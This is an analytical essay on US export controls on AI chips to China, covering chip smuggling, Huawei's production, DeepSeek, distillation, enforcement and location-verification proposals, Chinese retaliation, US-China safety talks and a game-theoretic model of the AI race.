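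Other routes start in the US. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

### How many chips can China make?

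Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans that expects Huawei to produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow while that percentage falls, because Nvidia's is growing so fast.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ widely. In June of that year Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Three months later SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *No Red Flags*, put the figure at 805,000. Much of the silicon in these chips was foreign, because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in violation of the controls. Without that stock, its output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower.

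Huawei's target for 2026 is 750,000 units of a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, according to AI Central. Each does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the target amounts to around 380,000 H100-equivalents. That is fewer than the 480,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, plans to double its capacity for the relevant type of chip in 2026, but China still cannot make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale.

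If the higher estimates of Huawei's output are right, China is less dependent on smuggling, but its supply of computing power would still not be close to America's. Chinese developers also preferred Nvidia chips when they could get them. Grunewald and Fist report that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

### What did DeepSeek show?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. Within a week of R1's release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Investors had noticed DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost only $5.6 million.

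That figure was the rental value of 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a little under two months, and it left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If so, the final training of V3 used about 4% of them, and the rest could run experiments and serve users. Amodei thought some of the 50,000 were chips Nvidia could still sell legally, some had arrived before a ban, and others had very likely been smuggled.

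The H800 was an H100 with slower links, and Nvidia could sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 to work around the slow links. They built it from many small "expert" networks, only a few of which process any given piece of text, and limited how many machines each piece could be sent to. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data moved.

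Opponents of the controls see this as proof that the controls failed, because a company without the best chips came close to the best American models, and scarcity had pushed it to use its chips more efficiently. Supporters reply that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia chips that the rules had not blocked. Amodei also argued that V3 was roughly as good as American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its training cost was in line with the usual decline in such costs.

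The supporters have the better argument about the controls themselves. V3 shows that the 2022 limit on link speed was a weak restriction, and BIS had already replaced it by the time the model came out. V3 gives little evidence of what a Chinese company could do without large numbers of Nvidia chips. But DeepSeek's efficiency gains were real, and they would help it get more from whatever chips it has.

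### How far behind are Chinese models?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the start of 2026, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Anthropic's May 2026 estimate of "at least several months" is consistent with that. Companies on both sides keep some models private, so the gap between their best internal models could be different.

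Seven months is a small gap for such a large difference in compute. In the simple model, a gap of that size means that America has 2.2 times as much compute if effective compute grows fourfold a year, or 3.8 times as much if it grows tenfold. The actual advantage was probably more than fivefold. Part of the mismatch is explained by the fact that American compute is divided among several companies and much of it is used to serve customers. Rented chips and the spread of better methods could explain more.

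Distillation is another likely reason. By training on the outputs of American models, Chinese companies can skip much of the original research. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says distillation lets Chinese companies come near the frontier at a fraction of the cost, but that doing it well requires a minimum amount of compute.

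Sources disagree about how much using US models to train Chinese ones has helped China catch up. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes a US official who says Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If the official is right, tighter chip controls alone would not block China's main way of catching up.

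Chinese executives say they need more chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Lin said serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Companies that want to buy American chips have a reason to complain about the ban, but the executives were also admitting a weakness to customers and investors.

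### Do better algorithms make chips less important?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

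China has enough chips for training on that scale. At typical efficiency, about 32,000 H100s, less than 2% of China's estimated stock, could perform 10^26 operations in three months. Kaplan's account also seems to conflict with Anthropic's paper from May, in which the company wrote that most gains in AI capabilities had historically come from using more compute. The two statements may refer to different periods, but Kaplan's is more recent, and it weakens the simple argument that whoever has more chips can train the better model.

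The stronger reply, from Anthropic, is that finding better algorithms also takes compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Lin's complaint about Alibaba fits this. On this view, the controls hold China back mainly by limiting how many ideas its researchers can test. But an algorithm is much easier to copy than a chip. DeepSeek published its methods, and employees can take ideas with them when they change jobs. China can therefore benefit from some experiments that it lacks the compute to run.

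Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls. They might have drawn level with American models or moved ahead, so the controls could have had an effect even though Chinese models stayed close. The seven-month gap could also have other causes, since American companies had more money and Beijing itself turned away some American chips. The evidence that the controls reduced China's supply of chips is much stronger than any estimate of how many months they added to the American lead.

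### What could better enforcement add?

BIS has few people to enforce the controls. In 2025 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist, and a total budget of $191 million. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026) think even this would not be enough, and want exporters and accredited auditors to do much of the checking.

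Visiting a data centre is not always enough to confirm that the chips are there. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say, the defendants sent the real servers to China and showed an inspector dummies with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check whether the equipment works. Another option is to ask owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which they could not do if they no longer had them.

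A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from a chip no more than 100 kilometres away. But replies vary in speed even when chips are in approved locations, so the server has to accept the slower ones. A smuggler can exploit this by relaying messages through an approved location to a chip somewhere else.

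In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package to make the delays more regular. In their simulations, the delays of honest replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide a detour of about 260 kilometres, and the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away. They have not built the hardware, and it would not cover chips already sold.

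A less precise check might be enough, since Kuala Lumpur is almost 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China. Avellar and Grunewald think that a version using security features in existing chips could be ready in about a year. It would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it would not detect remote access, because a chip in Malaysia stays where its owner says it is when someone abroad rents it. To detect remote access, they propose auditing how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer, which nobody yet does to enforce export controls.

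## Do the controls make the race more dangerous?

Tighter enforcement would probably lengthen the American lead, but the controls also affect how China behaves and how Americans argue about AI safety. Critics think the harm from these effects could outweigh the benefit of extending the lead by a few months.

### Denial and China's chip industry

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the drive and government support to develop faster. Developers who can buy Nvidia chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and then find it hard to switch. Without Nvidia chips, they have to get their programs working on Huawei's, which brings Huawei revenue and helps it find the faults in its software.

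Whether the controls are worth their downsides depends on how close superintelligence is, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). If it is close, and only the best American chips can produce it, delaying China by a few years could determine which country builds it first. If it is far off, the US is giving up the top end of the world's largest chip market for very little benefit, and Chinese chips will replace the American ones. In February 2026 Brookings thought that progress from scaling had stalled. It also noted that the Chinese company Zhipu had built GLM-5, a model that codes about as well as American models, entirely on Chinese chips.

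The claim that AI was hitting a wall soon proved wrong. In April, with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025, and by September Amodei was warning that AI had sped up drastically. Brookings' condition still seems reasonable, but it now supports strict controls.

Anthropic also disputes that the controls caused China's push to make its own chips. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 strategy in 2015. Its AI companies still want American chips. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge", and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

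This shows that Beijing would have paid for a chip industry anyway, but the controls may well have sped up its growth. Subsidies can help Huawei make chips, but Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's, and the controls gave them a reason to buy Huawei's. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment partly offset this effect by limiting how many chips Huawei can make for its new customers. Lifting the controls would not reliably slow the industry down, because selling chips to keep China dependent works only if Beijing cooperates, which it did not do with the H20 and H200.

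### Dominance and retaliation

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, focuses more on the reasons Americans give for the controls. Many people in Washington believe that the first country to build AI with human-level general ability will gain a decisive strategic advantage over every other country. If Chinese leaders take this seriously, they will see an American lead as a threat to their security, whatever American companies intend to do with it. The essay warns that they might attack data centres, or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, if they thought, even mistakenly, that American companies were about to succeed.

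The essay gives no sign that Chinese leaders are considering this, so it is a warning about what could happen. Economic retaliation has already happened, although China was not always responding to chip controls. The Cairo Review describes China's restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths as retaliation for American controls. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, attributes the rare-earth controls to American tariffs. The dates suggest that both are partly right:

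| American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | A day later: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| April 2025: tariffs | Two days later: licences required for seven rare earths |
| September 2025: restrictions extended to firms that blacklisted companies own | October 2025: much broader rare-earth controls |
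| November 2026: rule on remote access | Threats of countermeasures |

The third exchange ended in November 2025, when the US suspended its rule on affiliated firms and China suspended its broader rare-earth controls. The US suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, the same day as the wider trade truce. China has therefore shown that it can make the US give up part of its export controls. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), China had also suspended its ban on the three minerals, but only until late November 2026.

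Amodei's September essay, which said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, provoked an angry response even though it had no legal force. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It also argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

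After the November chip rule, Guo accused the US of "typical economic coercion" and promised necessary measures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The next day President Xi warmly welcomed Trump in Shenzhen. An economist quoted by China Money Network thinks Beijing blames the rule on divisions within the administration and sees Trump as its best hope of preventing more such rules. China's anger therefore does not reliably predict what it will do. But the reaction to Amodei's essay suggests that talk of winning does some damage by itself, and the US could stop such talk while keeping the controls.

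### Can the two countries still cooperate on safety?

The Cairo Review also argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime, since no rules could work without China. The two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, fit this account. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the US sent a technical team while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, says the Chinese side complained about chip controls. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) notes that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue.

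In 2026, however, the United States and China reached several agreements while the controls were in force. In May Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. They met again in November, only days after the new chip rule, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced this, runs one of the two bodies that directed the writing of the chip rule.

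The controls don't prevent all cooperation, but these agreements require very little of either side, and none of them limits what either country may build. Shortly before the November meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. The US had also opened the way to H200 sales earlier in the year, which may have helped the two sides cooperate. A deal to slow AI development would be much harder to reach. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked ABC News what cooperation on safety would look like while the US restricts China's access to the best chips.

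Anthropic claims the opposite, that talks are most likely to succeed when the US has a large lead. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, explains why that might be true. As long as China thinks it can catch up, it will refuse limits that would keep it behind. If it saw the gap widening and feared what American AI could do, it would want even a modest agreement that also restrained the US. McGuire therefore wants to tighten the controls as far as possible and keep them out of the safety talks.

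McGuire compares this with the Cold War, when the US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a limited nuclear test ban within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The US had far more nuclear weapons at the time, which supports the idea that a large lead helps. But the two countries did not agree to limit their missile forces until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. McGuire also reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. Strategists with those views would be especially suspicious of an offer from a rival that was far ahead. It's also unclear why a US with a two-year lead would accept limits.

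### Winning as an argument against restraint

President Trump's response to Amodei's essay shows how a lead can become a reason not to slow down. In mid-September Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that the US was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI wins". After meeting Xi later that month, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

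Amodei had expected a lead to make safety laws easier to pass, but Trump used the lead as an argument against them. The problem is harder if, as Anthropic says, the competition has no finish line, because the US could then never safely stop protecting its lead and start using it up.

Chip controls may not be to blame for this, though. Trump rejected a slowdown in the same year that his administration loosened the controls, so the argument about winning evidently doesn't depend on strict ones. In October 2023, the Biden administration tightened its chip thresholds and ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The administration with stricter chip controls therefore also regulated AI more at home, although the two administrations differed in many other ways. Even under Trump, the White House has published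 an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Amodei says it recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model that helps to separate these arguments. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI, and only one can win. The model works as follows:

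1. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. This is also the probability that its AI will be safe.
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
4. If the winner's AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*. The number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

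Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can accept defeat, with an expected payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, with an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is better for the laggard if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level that gives the laggard no reason to overtake. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

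To put this in months, suppose that taking every precaution would slow a team down by 24 months, so that a six-month lead gives Δ = 0.25. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*:

| Lead | Disaster if *e* = 0.5 | Disaster if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 75% |
| 12 months | 0% | 50% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% |

The zeros come from the assumption that full precautions remove all risk. Reading down the table, a longer lead makes the leader safer, which supports advocates of the controls. Critics can point to the rows, where more enmity makes the leader less safe. The *e* in the formula is the laggard's enmity, which here means how much China minds an American victory.

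Controls reduce the risk in this model only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase China's enmity, *e*. For example, if they stretch a six-month lead to nine months but raise *e* from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster stays at 50%. If they raise *e* to 1, the chance rises to about 63%. Nobody has measured *e*, so we can't tell from the model whether controls make the race more dangerous.

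Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous, which supports the case for export controls if they push Chinese companies out of contention. But Δ is the gap between the first team and the second, whichever countries they come from. If the two best American companies are a month apart, Δ is only about 0.04, even if China is two years behind. The lead over China then makes the winner safer only if a law or an agreement stops the American companies from racing each other. Surprisingly, teams in the model also take more care when they know less about everyone's capabilities. This seems to count against proposals to make AI development more open, but the model leaves out the agreements that openness might make possible.

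The model's biggest omission for this debate is any way for the laggard to respond to being held back. It fixes capabilities and enmity before the race begins. A real laggard can build its own chips, smuggle them, copy the leader's methods or block exports of minerals, and China has done all of these to some extent. The controls may also make China's leaders more averse to an American victory. The model treats a longer lead as something that happens to both teams, but the critics mainly object to what the US has to do to get it.

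### Trading chips for safety

Some researchers would use the controls as a bargaining tool. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety standards for AI development and check whether countries followed them. Only countries that passed could import large numbers of advanced chips. The threat of losing access would last because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

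Belfield would build this up from the existing controls in four phases. Manufacturers would first give each chip a unique identity and record its sales in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Auditors would then make random checks on who held the chips. Chips made later would have security features such as location verification. The participating countries would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the last phase.

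Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, and that countries without access might resent it as unfair, as many resent the nuclear treaty. China might also see it as hostile. Belfield responds that the agreement would give China a way to earn access, which the existing controls do not. Even so, Belfield expects the agency to start without China, partly because China objects to the chip controls.

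The proposal dates from 2024, when the US was still refusing to sell China its better chips. The US has since agreed to sell the H200, and none of the main conditions BIS attached requires the buyer to develop AI more safely. Washington has therefore given up part of what it could have offered in a safety deal, though Beijing's reluctance to import the chips suggests that the Chinese government valued the offer less than Chinese companies did. The Cairo Review also proposes easing controls on chips for running models, but as a first step to build trust. McGuire rejects that approach because the US would have to hope that China kept its side of the bargain.

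Controlling chips could also help the two countries check that both were keeping to an agreed slowdown. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors start by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Inspectors could do this immediately if governments let them in. Each data centre would then keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would check it by re-running some of the work. The aim would be to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. This second stage is much harder, partly because the inspectors would need computers that both countries trusted.

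Scher and Thiergart think that export controls make the task easier because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But controls also create hidden stocks of chips. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for inspectors to follow, and that tracking would become much harder if chip production spread to more manufacturers. If the controls have encouraged China to build a separate chip industry, they have contributed to both problems.

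Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's stock of AI chips by the end of 2025. In principle, the smuggled chips could support about twenty simultaneous three-month training runs of 10^26 operations each. Owners who expected to lose these chips would have a strong reason to hide them, so a slowdown agreement might have to let Chinese companies declare their smuggled chips and keep them.
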